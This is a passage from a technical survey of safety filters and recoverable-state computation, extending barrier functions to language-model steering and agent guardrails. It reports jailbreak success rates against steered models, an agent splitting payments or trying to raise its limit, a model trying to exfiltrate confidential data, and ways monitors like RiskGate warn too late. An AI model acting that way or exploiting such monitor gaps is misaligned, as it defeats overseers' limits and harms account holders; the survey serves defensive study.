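The designer has to decide in advance what the gate will do when the quadratic program has no solution. It can switch to a fallback such as full braking, or it can soften the condition, as in the racing filter, and accept an action that may not be safe. Neither can prevent a crash here, because from 34 metres at 20 m/s the car hits the wall at about 8 m/s even under full braking.

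*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test for whether a solution exists when there is one barrier condition and each control has its own limits. In effect, the test sets every control to whichever end of its range helps most and checks whether the condition holds. The method can also report that rounding errors leave a case unresolved. But the test covers only the present state. At 39 metres it would find a solution for the car, even though the car is already certain to crash.

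*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) certifies a region in which the quadratic program continues to have a solution, even when several rules apply at once.

### Making a barrier from a set

If engineers already have a control-invariant set, they can turn it into a barrier function. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, do this for linear systems and convex sets, which are sets without dents or holes. Their score for a state x is

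h(x) = 1 − the smallest factor by which the set can be scaled and still contain x.

The score is 1 at the centre of the set, 0 on its boundary and negative outside. The gate requires the next score to be at least (1 − s) times the current score, where the designer chooses s between 0 and 1.

In the Simplex example, where each step doubles the deviation x and adds a limited correction u, the kernel runs from −1 to 1, so the score is 1 − |x|. At x = 0.5, a controller proposes u = −0.2, which would move x to 0.8 and lower the score from 0.5 to 0.2. With s = 1, the gate allows this correction because it requires only that x stay in the set. With s = 0.5, the next score must be at least 0.25, so the gate changes the correction to −0.25.

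Some available action always satisfies such a gate, even though the controls are limited. Suppose x lies on the boundary of a copy of the set scaled by 0.5. Then 2x lies on the boundary of the full set, where some available action keeps the system inside. Because the system is linear, half of that action keeps x inside the half-size copy, so the score never has to fall.

Wabersich and colleagues tested the gate on an electric motor that needed a decision every 150 microseconds. The slowest decision took 28.04 microseconds, so the method is fast enough for equipment with very tight time limits. The method also guarantees that a system slightly outside the set returns to it, but only if the system starts within a larger control-invariant set. It can't help a system in a state from which no control can keep it safe, and engineers still have to find the first set by other means.

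Ong and colleagues build the barriers for their spacecraft gates from fallback controllers, a method for systems where the whole set is hard to find. Their calculation includes the limits on the controls.

### Barriers inside language models

A language model produces text in small pieces called *tokens*. It computes long lists of numbers, called *hidden states*, for each token. In 2026, researchers applied barrier functions to these numbers, hoping to stop the model before it wrote harmful text.

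In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to give positive scores to hidden states from safe answers and negative scores to those from harmful answers. They labeled every token of a harmful answer unsafe, including those before the harm appeared, so the score partly predicts whether an answer will become harmful. If a hidden state violates the barrier condition while the model is writing, the method shifts it by the smallest amount that satisfies the condition.

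The calculation assumes that the shift can have any direction and size, which is like giving the car brakes that stop it instantly. Under that assumption, any smooth score works as a barrier function, except at points where no small change in the hidden state affects the score, and there is no need to look for dead ends.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on four small open models, using prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text. Some of the training data came from nine of the ten attack types, but with different harmful requests. The tenth type, the adaptive attack, was not used in training and used prompts optimised against the defended model.

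| Model | Nine attacks, no steering | Nine attacks, steering | Adaptive attack, no steering | Adaptive attack, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

The method almost eliminated successes by the nine known types of attack, but the adaptive attack still often succeeded on three of the models. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a learned score stays within bounds. The barrier has no effect on harmful text that gets a good score. The theorem also treats each hidden state as a small step from the last, which only approximates how the model works.

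*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where steering is less direct. It studies an idealised transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and treats its successive layers as moments in time. The gate can change only the first token's hidden state, but the toxicity score depends on the last token's. A change to the first token affects how the last one moves, and only then its score, so the score has relative degree two, like the car's distance from the wall.

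Singh and colleagues' guarantee assumes that changes to the first token have some effect on how the score develops, and that the gate can make changes of any size. The necessary change can be very large where the effect is weak. They make no claim for cases where the size of the changes is limited, because the condition may then have no solution. The guarantee also excludes prompts that start too close to the toxicity limit or approach it too fast.

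Singh and colleagues tested the gate on a toy model with two tokens. In 150 runs, the score never crossed the toxicity limit, but in 1.3% of them it came closer to the limit than the margin the theorem guarantees. They suggest that this happened because the simulation updated the steering at intervals and the theorem assumes continuous updates, but they didn't test that explanation.

Unlimited steering is also hard to justify in practice, because strong steering damages the model. When Tran and colleagues raised the steering strength on Qwen2-1.5B from 0.01 to 1, the adaptive attack's success rate fell from 24.8% to 2.7%. But the model then refused 77% of harmless test prompts, up from 29%, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

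## How hard is the recoverable set to compute, and which errors are tolerable?

A gate must be able to identify the recoverable states, or at least enough of them to be useful. If the system has finitely many states, a computer can find the viability kernel exactly. The computation for each state is simple, but there may be far too many states for this to be practical.

### Counting states

The backward recursion re-examines every remaining state in every round. A faster method counts each safe state's moves to safe states. It discards any state whose count is zero, then subtracts one from the count of each state that has a move to the discarded state. In the six-state example, E starts with a count of zero, so the method discards it immediately. That brings D's count to zero, and discarding D brings C's count to zero. A's count falls from two to one, so A stays.

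The method processes each move at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of moves. With disturbances, it counts actions instead of moves, and discards an action as soon as one of its possible outcomes has been removed.

The recoverable set is hard to compute mainly because each added variable multiplies the number of states. A warehouse robot that can stand in any of 100 places has 100 states. Three such robots together have a million states, and six have a trillion.

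The same problem arises for continuous systems when a computer divides their states into a grid. With 100 points per variable, the car's distance and speed need 10,000 cells. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions make six variables, which need a trillion cells. A computer that checks ten million cells a second would take more than a day to complete one round of the recursion. Kaynama and Oishi (2013), in *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, put the practical limit for grids at four variables.

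### What no algorithm can decide

For computer programs in general, the problem is worse than slow. No algorithm can tell, for every program, which of its states are recoverable.

The proof turns any program into a safety problem. The state is the contents of the program's memory and the instruction it is about to run, and the only available action is to run that instruction. A state counts as a failure if the program has halted. The starting state is then recoverable exactly when the program never halts. An algorithm that decided recoverability for every such system would therefore solve the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

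If the starting state is a dead end, running the program for long enough will reveal it. If the state is recoverable, the program keeps running, but running it never proves that it will run forever.

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so the counting method would work in principle, but one kilobyte of memory has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible contents. The theorem also rules out only a method that works for every program. People can still prove that some programs never halt, and a gate can approve what someone has proved recoverable and refuse everything else.

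### Errors on the inside and on the outside

Such a gate uses an *inner approximation*, a set that lies wholly inside the viability kernel. An *outer approximation* contains the whole kernel and usually some dead ends as well. At 20 m/s, the car needs 40 metres to stop. An inner approximation that requires 45 metres only makes the gate brake early, but an outer approximation that requires 38 metres lets the car into states from which it will crash.

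An inner approximation preserves the guarantee only if the gate also has a way to keep the system safe from each state in the set. Suppose the set contained only one state, the car 100 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. That state is recoverable, but every action takes the car out of the set, so the gate theorem doesn't apply. The gate needs either a control-invariant set or a plan that keeps the system safe after it leaves the set. Many methods produce one or the other along with the approximation.

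An outer approximation can still trigger an immediate alarm, because no state outside it can be kept safe. If a designer also has an inner approximation, the gap between the two limits how many recoverable states the inner one can be missing.

It is easy to produce an outer approximation by mistake. Kaynama and Oishi describe a system with two variables, x₁ and x₂, which must both stay between −1 and 1. A single control u, also between −1 and 1, affects both:

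x₁′ = x₁ + u and x₂′ = x₂ − u.

Computing a kernel for each variable separately saves work, but it can make dead ends look recoverable. Setting u = −x₁ holds x₁ still and setting u = x₂ holds x₂ still, so each variable alone is recoverable everywhere. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, however, holding x₁ still requires u = −1, while holding x₂ still requires u = 1. The control cancels out of the sum x₁ + x₂, which grows exponentially unless it is zero, so the kernel is only the diagonal x₂ = −x₁ and every other state in the square is a dead end.

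Kaynama and Oishi prove that splitting a system into parts gives the exact kernel if the parts don't affect each other and each has its own controls and limits. They also give a change of variables that brings some linear systems close enough to this form for splitting to give an inner approximation, and apply it to a six-variable system.

### When a grid labels a dead end as safe

Even when a grid is small enough to compute with, the resulting kernel may be neither an inner nor an outer approximation of the true one, and may label unsafe states as safe. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) make this point in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* and credit it to 1999 work by Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre.

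The car shows how this can happen. Suppose the grid points are 5 metres and 5 m/s apart, and the car is 35 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, which is a dead end. After a second of full braking, it is 17.5 metres from the wall, between two grid points. Saint-Pierre's algorithm keeps the starting state if any grid point in a small region around the car's new state survives. If the region extends 2.5 metres each way, it includes the point at 20 metres, so the algorithm can treat the car as 2.5 metres farther from the wall than it is. The same error occurs at every later step.

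| Seconds of full braking | Speed | True distance | Distance on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m/s | 35 m | 35 m |
| 1 | 15 m/s | 17.5 m | 20 m |
| 2 | 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m |
| 3 | 5 m/s | in the wall | 5 m |
| 4 | 0 m/s | – | 5 m |

The algorithm keeps the state, but the real car hits the wall at about 7 m/s. The error approaches zero as the grid gets finer, but an engineer can't tell from that whether a particular grid is fine enough.

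Tabbara and colleagues avoid the problem by accounting for every state in a cell instead of using one point to represent them all. For each cell and action, they compute a box that is certain to contain every state the system could reach from anywhere in the cell. This requires a known limit on how fast nearby states can move apart. They then give the cell two scores. The lower score assumes the worst state in the cell and the worst cell the box touches, and the upper score assumes the best of both.

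If the lower score is positive, every state in the cell is recoverable. If the upper score is zero or negative, and the calculation included every available action, no state in the cell is recoverable. The method splits the undecided cells and recomputes their scores. A gate can treat any cells still undecided at the end as unsafe, so the result is an inner approximation however coarse the grid is.

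One of their tests used a simplified car that drives at constant speed, can only steer, and has to avoid a round obstacle. On a grid of 1.7 million cells, the method proved 56% of the cells recoverable and 27% unrecoverable, and left 17% undecided. They simulated 1,000 steps from a random state in each recoverable cell, and no run failed. In a harder version of the problem, where the system also had to reach a target, the method classified 88% to 98% of the volume for systems with two to four variables, taking 5 to 32 minutes on a laptop. With five variables, it ran out of memory after classifying 11.5%.

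The guarantee applies to a system that moves in steps, so it doesn't rule out a collision between steps. The tests also treated each computed next state as exact. Monnet and colleagues address both problems by calculating with ranges of numbers instead of single ones, which accounts for rounding errors and for the motion between steps. For their car on a hilly road, they found the starting ellipses in 10 seconds. Extending these to a larger inner approximation and computing an outer one took 1 hour and 23 minutes, although the system has only two variables.

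### Shapes instead of cells

For larger systems, researchers can describe the whole set with a simple shape instead of a grid. This works best for *linear* systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the control.

Maidens and colleagues rewrite the backward recursion so that each round finds all the states from which the system can reach the previous set in one step, then keeps those in the original safe set. Fast methods for finding these reachable sets already existed. If time is continuous, they first shrink the safe set by the maximum distance the state can move in one time step. For a car that covers at most 4 metres per step, this forbids the last 4 metres before the wall, so a car outside that strip at every step can't hit the wall between steps. They prove that the loss from this shrinking approaches zero as the steps get shorter.

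One of several ways to represent the sets is with *polytopes*, shapes with flat sides and corners. Polytopes give the exact answer for a linear system that moves in steps, if the safe set and the set of controls are polytopes too, though the number of corners can multiply in every round. In a two-variable test, the kernel had 34 corners and took 1.65 seconds to compute, but the method was impractical beyond four variables.

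An *ellipsoid* needs only a centre and a table of numbers for its shape, so its description doesn't grow from round to round. But the overlap of two ellipsoids is usually not an ellipsoid, so the method has to replace it with an ellipsoid that fits inside, which loses some good states each time. Mitchell rates the method's accuracy as only fair. The method can allow for disturbances and produces the controls that keep the system safe, and researchers have used it on a drone model with 12 variables.

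Another method finds the recoverable state farthest in a given direction, repeats this for many directions, and joins the resulting points, called *support vectors*, into a polytope. Every state in the polytope is recoverable as long as the system is linear and the safe set is convex. In that case, if two plans keep the system safe from two starting states, their average keeps it safe from the state halfway between them. The same calculation also gives an outer approximation.

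Maidens and colleagues used support vectors to model the temperature at 20 points along a rod heated from one end, with one variable per point. They also applied the method to the anaesthetic model for a 90-minute operation, and the computation took under 12 minutes. States with too little drug in the slowest-absorbing tissues could not be kept safe, because the pump could not make up the shortfall even at its maximum rate. This supports the practice of giving a large first dose before limiting the rate.

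| Method | Kind of system | Largest example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid | almost any | about 4 variables | no guarantee at a given resolution |
| Grid with upper and lower scores | moves in steps | 4 variables, mostly classified | inner and outer approximations |
| Boxes and ranges | continuous time | 2 variables | inner and outer approximations |
| Polytopes | linear | 4 variables | exact, if time moves in steps |
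| Ellipsoids | linear | 12 variables | inner approximation |
| Support vectors | linear, moves in steps, no disturbances | 20 variables | inner and outer approximations |

The results for ellipsoids and support vectors usually cover a fixed period, such as the length of the operation. They guarantee permanent safety only if the recursion stops changing the set within that period.

*Polynomial optimisation* can handle some nonlinear systems. When the dynamics are polynomials, it searches for a barrier function that is also a polynomial. The barrier condition then requires another polynomial never to be negative. This is hard to check directly, but it is guaranteed if the polynomial can be written as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is positive everywhere. Computers can search efficiently for a barrier whose condition can be written this way, and any barrier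 they find comes with a proof that it is valid.

The search can also fail, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. Kaynama and Oishi warn that a certificate may not exist even for a system with very simple dynamics. The problem also grows quickly with the number of variables, though more slowly than a grid does. A polynomial of degree four has 210 coefficients in six variables and 10,626 in twenty.

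### Sets learned by neural networks

A neural network can represent a set in many more variables than a grid can, because it doesn't store a value for every cell. Derajić describes early networks trained to reproduce safety values or labels already computed for small systems. Others learn by trial and error in a simulator, or are trained until their scores satisfy the safety equation or a barrier condition at many sampled states.

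Chen and colleagues point out that meeting a barrier condition at the sampled states does not guarantee anything about the states in between. Small errors matter most near the boundary. At 20 m/s and 39 metres, the car's true safety value is −1 metre, so a network that is 2 metres too optimistic classifies a dead end as safe. At 100 metres, the same error does not change the classification. If the engineer could prove that the network is never wrong by more than 2 metres, the gate could require a score of at least 2 metres, and every state it accepted would be recoverable. Derajić adds that even when the sign is right, the network can misestimate how the score changes from state to state, and a gate that uses this information may then restrict the wrong actions.

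The survey *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes two ways to verify a network after training. One of them, *probabilistic verification*, runs the system from many random starting states that score above some threshold and uses the results to put an upper bound on the failure rate. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports how much of the state space passes such a test, which requires a failure rate of at most 1% at a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. For a set chosen in advance, 2,292 runs without a failure would be enough, since a set with a higher failure rate would pass by luck less than once in ten billion attempts. In one experiment, the learned set passed the test throughout the region of interest.

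This is strong evidence about typical runs, but one run in a hundred could still fail, and the failures may all start in the same small region of the set. The evidence also covers only runs of the tested length.

*Deterministic verification* is meant to rule out every failure. One approach checks the barrier condition at many points and covers the gaps between them using a limit on how fast the network's output can change. In high dimensions, this again requires too many points. Verification can also improve the network. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) looks for states where the learned safety conditions fail and trains the network further on them.

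In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) compute a coarse set before the system runs. This takes little computation and gives a probabilistic guarantee, but it leaves out many states that belong in the set. While the system runs, they re-examine the excluded states near its current position and add some of them to the set. In simulated drone races, this raised the share of runs that reached the goal safely.

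Without verification, failure rates for the humanoid robot's networks range from 0.2% to 72%. Eisele and colleagues did much better with a filter trained inside a model of the system learned from data. The filter is rewarded for each step that is both safe and within the region where the model is reliable, and penalized for leaving either. The system then collects more data with the filter running, which improves the model and allows the next filter to be less strict.

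They tested it on a cart that has to balance a pole while driving close to the end of its track, and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables. None of the ten training runs on the cart had more than one failure. On both tasks, failures were at least a hundred times rarer than with the other methods. But these counts exclude failures during the initial data collection, which had no safety constraints and took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. On a real robot, that stage could be the most dangerous.

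### When the model is wrong

Every calculation so far assumes the modelled dynamics are correct. An exact kernel for the wrong dynamics guarantees nothing about the real system, and a finer grid or a longer proof does not fix this. Suppose the engineer models the car as braking at 5 m/s², but the real brakes manage only 4.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the gate accepts the car 42 metres from the wall, because the modelled stopping distance is only 40 metres. The real car needs 44.4 metres and hits the wall at about 4.7 m/s.

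If engineers can put a limit on the error, they can treat it as a disturbance. The real next state is then

f(x, u) + e,

where f is the model and e is an unknown error no larger than some bound ε. The recursion then computes the robust kernel, which Mitchell describes as a way to allow for bounded errors in the model. In each round, some action's predicted next state must lie at least ε inside the surviving set.

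In the Simplex example, each step doubles the deviation x and adds a correction of at most 1 in either direction. If x starts at the edge r of a set that runs from −r to r, a full correction brings it to 2r − 1. An error of up to ε can raise that to 2r − 1 + ε, which must be at most r for the system to stay in the set, so r can be at most 1 − ε. The set must also absorb an error when x is near zero, so r must be at least ε.

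| Largest model error (ε) | Robust kernel |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 to 0.9 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| more than 0.5 | empty |

Suppose a gate uses the original kernel, which was computed without accounting for an error of 0.1. If the error always pushes outward, a system starting at x = 1 moves to 1.1, 1.3, 1.7 and then 2.5, even with full correction. It passes the limit of 10 on the seventh step.

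Error bounds also let engineers use the fast linear methods on nonlinear systems, by treating the difference between the system and a linear model as an error. A tighter bound gives a larger computed set. For the tilt of their drone, Pordal and colleagues derived an exact bound from the geometry of rotation, because a generic bound would have shrunk the set more as the permitted tilt grew.

A bound that comes from data is less certain. Eisele and colleagues checked their cart model at thousands of states and found that, wherever the filter relied on the model, its next-step prediction was off by less than 0.01. But they tested only two flat slices of a four-variable space, so the error could be larger elsewhere. A model can also leave out a variable. Brakes weaken as they heat up, so if the state doesn't include their temperature, a bound measured with cold brakes may fail at the bottom of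 a long hill.

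## Can the method protect against failures by language-model agents?

A *language-model agent* is a program that lets a language model choose actions, such as clicking on a page, buying a product or running a command. Nobody has a formula for how a shop, an office network or a customer will respond to each action, so a model of the web has to leave out far more than a model of brakes that ignores how they weaken with heat. A gate for such an agent still needs a state, a set of actions, dynamics and a definition of failure, and researchers have started to supply them for small, well-defined tasks.

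### What counts as a state when the agent sees only text

The state has to include everything that limits what the agent can do later, and that is often more than the current page shows.

| | Browsing | Buying | Running tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | pages open, data already entered | items in the cart, changes still allowed | files, permissions, running jobs, money committed |
| Action | click a link or submit a form | add or remove an item, or pay | run a command |
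| Dynamics | how each site responds | how prices and the cart change | how the connected systems respond |
| Failure | private data reaches the wrong site | the order exceeds the budget | the agent deletes the only copy of a file |

*From Refusal to Recovery* makes these definitions precise. In its model, the agent's action is a piece of text, and a separate rule turns the text into a change in the world. For example, "steer left" may move the wheels directly, or a human driver may hear it as advice and decide what to do. Failure depends on the outcome, such as a collision or an overdrawn account. Most guardrails, the developers' term for gates on language models, instead check the text itself for signs of danger.

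The agent never sees the state directly. It reads a description of it, and the model bundles everything the agent has recently read and done into an internal state, z. The viability kernel then becomes

{ z | some way of choosing text keeps D(z) out of failure forever },

where D translates each internal state into a state of the world.

This translation works only if the text determines everything that matters for safety. Suppose a page shows a cart total of $45 but leaves out a delivery charge, which could be $3 or $10. If the budget is $50, the order could be within budget or over it, and the text would be the same. The paper notes that a careful gate would accept z only if every state z could stand for were safe, but it uses a single estimate to keep the mathematics simple. Its safety score also averages over random outcomes, so an action with a small chance of disaster can still get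 a good score.

### The gatekeeper proposal

The Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had a much more ambitious plan. It set out to build a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that checks what other AI systems propose to do. The gatekeeper would use a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of acceptable outcomes. It would let a system act only with a proof that the system's behaviour meets the specification in the model.

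Whether the proof guarantees a recoverable next state or only a safe one depends on how much time the specification covers. If it covers only the state right after the action, the proof shows only that this state is safe. If it covers the next hour, the proof also rules out dead ends that lead to failure within the hour. A gatekeeper for a power grid could still approve a plan that avoids blackouts for an hour but leaves the batteries too low for the evening. To rule out every dead end, the proof has to cover all later times or show that the plan ends in a set of states where the grid can be kept safe. A predictive safety filter needs a terminal set for the same reason.

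### A guardrail that learns which states are recoverable

*From Refusal to Recovery* trains its guardrail, ReGuard, on simulated failures and doesn't attempt a proof. ReGuard is a further-trained version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta released in September 2024.

A language model produces a number for every token it could write next, and normally a higher number makes the token more likely. Training turned each number into a safety value, which estimates how close the system will come to failure if the model writes that token and then acts as safely as possible. The token with the highest value is the fallback. If the value for the agent's proposed action is zero or negative, the guardrail replaces the action with the fallback.

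The training used the discounted safety equation, with a discount factor of 0.99. Two adjustments made it work for text:

- The distance from failure can change only when a complete action takes effect, so the training applied the discount once per action and not once per token.
- The model could choose only from tokens that the original model considered plausible. Training for safety alone can otherwise turn the output into gibberish.

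In the main test, a simulated car drove at a constant 10 m/s along a track with two round obstacles. It could not brake, and its tightest turn had a radius of 12 metres. Every half second, the controller read a description of the car's surroundings and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. Training for this test also rewarded reaching the end of the track, so a state got a positive score only if the car could get there without crashing.

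The researchers first let each controller drive the whole way.

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned with full access to the state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Short-sighted, taught by the full-access controller | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Short-sighted, taught by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
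| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The two short-sighted controllers learned from feedback on each action separately. One was rewarded for agreeing with the controller that had full access to the state, and it did slightly better than ReGuard, but a developer who already had such a controller would have little need for another. The other, more realistic one learned from a language model's judgments of whether each action would keep the car safe, and it succeeded far less often than ReGuard.

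All the general-purpose models in the table were released between May 2024 and August 2025, and the only one from 2025, GPT-5, had little time to reason. Their scores are therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026. Some scores also look odd. For example, GPT-4o, used as a monitor, misjudged almost every action, safe or unsafe. To be wrong that consistently, a monitor would have to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones and then reverse the labels, so the wording of the question or the scoring may be at fault.

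ReGuard's monitor overestimated how well the fallback could keep the car safe. It approved 99% of the actions from which the fallback succeeded, but flagged only 56% of those from which it failed. The monitor's classification of states as recoverable closely matched that of the full-access controller, so the main weakness was probably the fallback. A state can be recoverable for a better driver but not for the gate's fallback. The gate theorem avoids this problem by requiring a fallback that keeps the system in the set, but ReGuard has no such guarantee. Requiring a score well above zero would make ReGuard more cautious, but the right margin would have to be found by testing.

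### Why a good fallback came too late

In a second test, an ordinary language-model agent drove, and the guardrail stepped in only when its monitor flagged a problem. The researchers compared ReGuard with a version of LlamaGuard, Meta's safety classifier. They retrained LlamaGuard for the driving task on 200,000 proposed actions, each labeled by whether the next state was a failure.

The retrained classifier therefore learned the next-state check. Suppose the car is 16 metres from the edge of the track and heading straight for it. The car needs 12 metres to turn parallel to the edge, and each decision to go straight takes it 5 metres closer.

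| Distance to the edge | If the car goes straight | Immediate-failure monitor | Can the car still turn in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m | 11 m left | approve | yes |
| 11 m | 6 m left | approve | no |
| 6 m | 1 m left | approve | no |
| 1 m | off the track | refuse | no |

By the time the retrained classifier raises an alarm, even a perfect driver would leave the track. This explains why the short-sighted controller that had learned from the full-access one brought no substantial improvement as the classifier's fallback, even though it reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove all the way. ReGuard's monitor and fallback were trained together, so the monitor tended to raise an alarm while the fallback could still help. ReGuard had the highest success rate with each of the three agents it guarded, although it was trained with only the smallest model.

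On its own, the classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action. A real car travelling at 10 m/s would keep moving after its controller refused to steer. The classifier's success rate was no higher than that of the unguarded agents.

### A shopping cart with a dead end

In the second setting, a web shop, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout. Going over the budget counted as a failure only at checkout, so a cart worth $470 was still safe at the start.

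*From Refusal to Recovery* shows one run in detail. The cart held seven items, priced at $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99, so at least two had to stay in it. The last column of the table gives the lowest total the agent could still reach.

| Llama-3.1-8B removes | Cart total | Removals left | Lowest possible total at checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | $469.89 | 5 | $31.46 |
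| $68.50 | $401.39 | 4 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | 3 | $31.46 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | 2 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | 1 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | 0 | $118.98 |

After the third removal, the agent could no longer meet the budget and would miss it by at least 99 cents, although the removal had lowered the total, as every removal does, and two removals were left. ReGuard also removed the $14.47 item, as its first move. Only one pair of the remaining items fit the budget, and ReGuard kept that pair.

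This setting has the kind of dead end that the theory describes, but the test used only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded from seven of them, and so did GPT-4o without any special training. The small model that ReGuard was built from succeeded from five, but a difference of two carts could easily be luck. GPT-4o's result suggests that even a general model that drives badly from a text description can sometimes find the safe path in a familiar task such as shopping.

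In the third setting, the guardrail, ReGuard, advised a simulated driver played by Llama-3.1-8B. When ReGuard gave advice only if it detected danger, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. Another version of the driver did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent. Its success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, but it still failed in 57.1% of runs. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering direction, so this test measured whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out the right move.

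### A guardrail that checks only the next state

In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write rules in logic and require the agent to express each action in a fixed format. A program called a solver then rejects any action whose resulting state would break a rule.

In their first test, the state records how much the agent has transferred that day, the daily limit and the agent's level of authority. The limit is 500, and the agent's level of authority is too low to change it. The agent tries to get around the limit by splitting a large payment into small ones or by raising the limit. The guardrail stopped both kinds of attack and blocked no legitimate transfers with any of the five models that produced usable runs. A conventional system that judged each transfer separately got half of the cases right with four of the models. A language model acting as judge got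 between 43% and 100% right. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 15 seconds for the judge.

Wu and colleagues describe these tests as illustrations of the mechanism, so the perfect scores don't establish how well it would work on varied tasks. The result is still what the theory predicts, because once the state includes the running total, the problem is the same as that of the payment agent with a daily limit, and the next-state check is exact. The conventional system failed because its state left out the running total, and looking further ahead would not have fixed that.

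Wu and colleagues also prove that no sequence of approved actions leads to a state that breaks a rule. They assume that a refusal leaves the system exactly as it was, which is the harmless no-op assumption again. Under many contracts, though, charges continue after a refusal. Suppose an agent may spend £500 a month and has spent £400. It proposes to rent a server for £20 an hour with a minimum term of ten hours. If the state records only money already paid, the first hour brings the total to £420 and the check approves the rental. The total will then reach £600 even if the gate refuses every later action. A designer can fix this by counting money as soon as the agent commits it, but only if the designer knows about the commitment.

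The proof also requires each action to have a single predictable outcome. The solver approves an action if it finds at least one way for the action, the state and the rules to be consistent. If an action had several possible outcomes, the solver would approve it even if only one of them satisfied the rules.

In the second test, Kimi k2.5 tried to copy confidential data from an internal network to the public internet. In the sixth of twelve rounds, the guardrail let it read the data and marked the session. The rules then barred that session from the public network, and the agent eventually gave up. That was the right outcome here, but the rules would also block an honest agent that still had to send a harmless message outside, and a next-state check would not warn that agent before it opened the file.

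### How much of Aubin's theory carries over

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply Aubin's theory to these agents. Marín and Chaudhary worry that an agent can keep all its permissions and still become dangerous as its behaviour drifts. Their system, RiskGate, collects statistics on how far the agent's recent behaviour differs from its usual pattern, how unequally it treats different groups, and how stable the system's own settings are. A state is safe if these statistics stay within three limits.

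| Aubin's term | What it becomes in RiskGate |
|---|---|
| Viability kernel | states from which the system can stay within the limits or stop |
| Regulation map | keep the current thresholds, tighten them, or stop |
| Exit function, the time at which a system leaves the safe set | a straight-line forecast from recent measurements |

The framework uses the terms of viability theory but doesn't specify how the statistics will change after the agent acts or after RiskGate tightens a threshold. Without such a rule, nobody can work backwards from the limits to find the states that are safe now but can't be kept safe. Aubin's regulation map contains only actions that keep the system in the kernel, while RiskGate's contains actions that don't loosen the thresholds.

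Marín and Chaudhary prove that the kernel isn't empty, but they first enlarge the safe set to include every state in which the system has stopped. RiskGate can then change nothing until it reaches a limit, stop, and count as safe forever. Counting "the driver has pressed the stop button" as safe would likewise make every state of the car recoverable, even though a car 25 metres from the wall at 20 m/s would still hit it.

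Marín and Chaudhary call the theorem deliberately weak. To stay within the original limits without stopping, RiskGate would have to counteract drift at least as fast as it occurs, which they leave as an assumption. The protection the theorem gives therefore depends on what happens after the agent stops. An agent that reviews loan applications can usually stop between applications, but one that stops halfway through moving a company's database may leave the database unusable.

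The forecast can also predict failure too late. In a worked example, a loan system gradually becomes biased. After 300 decisions, RiskGate's overall index is on course to reach zero in 1,219 more, but the system would break the fairness limit in 181. The index is a weighted average, so two healthy measurements can keep it above zero after the third has failed. Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative because it can't be earlier than the true exit, but a warning should err early, not late. RiskGate also tracks each limit separately, and in the example it intervenes because of a separate target for unequal treatment.

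In another example, an attacker splits $24,000 into five transfers of $4,800, each just below the amount that needs a second approval. The index hardly changes. A separate rule about repeated payments blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has been sent, although the rule's conditions as written were already met at the third transfer.

Both examples are calculations with assumed numbers. Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection rates, false alarms or comparisons with other systems, and leave these to later work. So far, RiskGate is a proposal for monitoring agents that uses terms from viability theory but does not provide the theory's guarantee.

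### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

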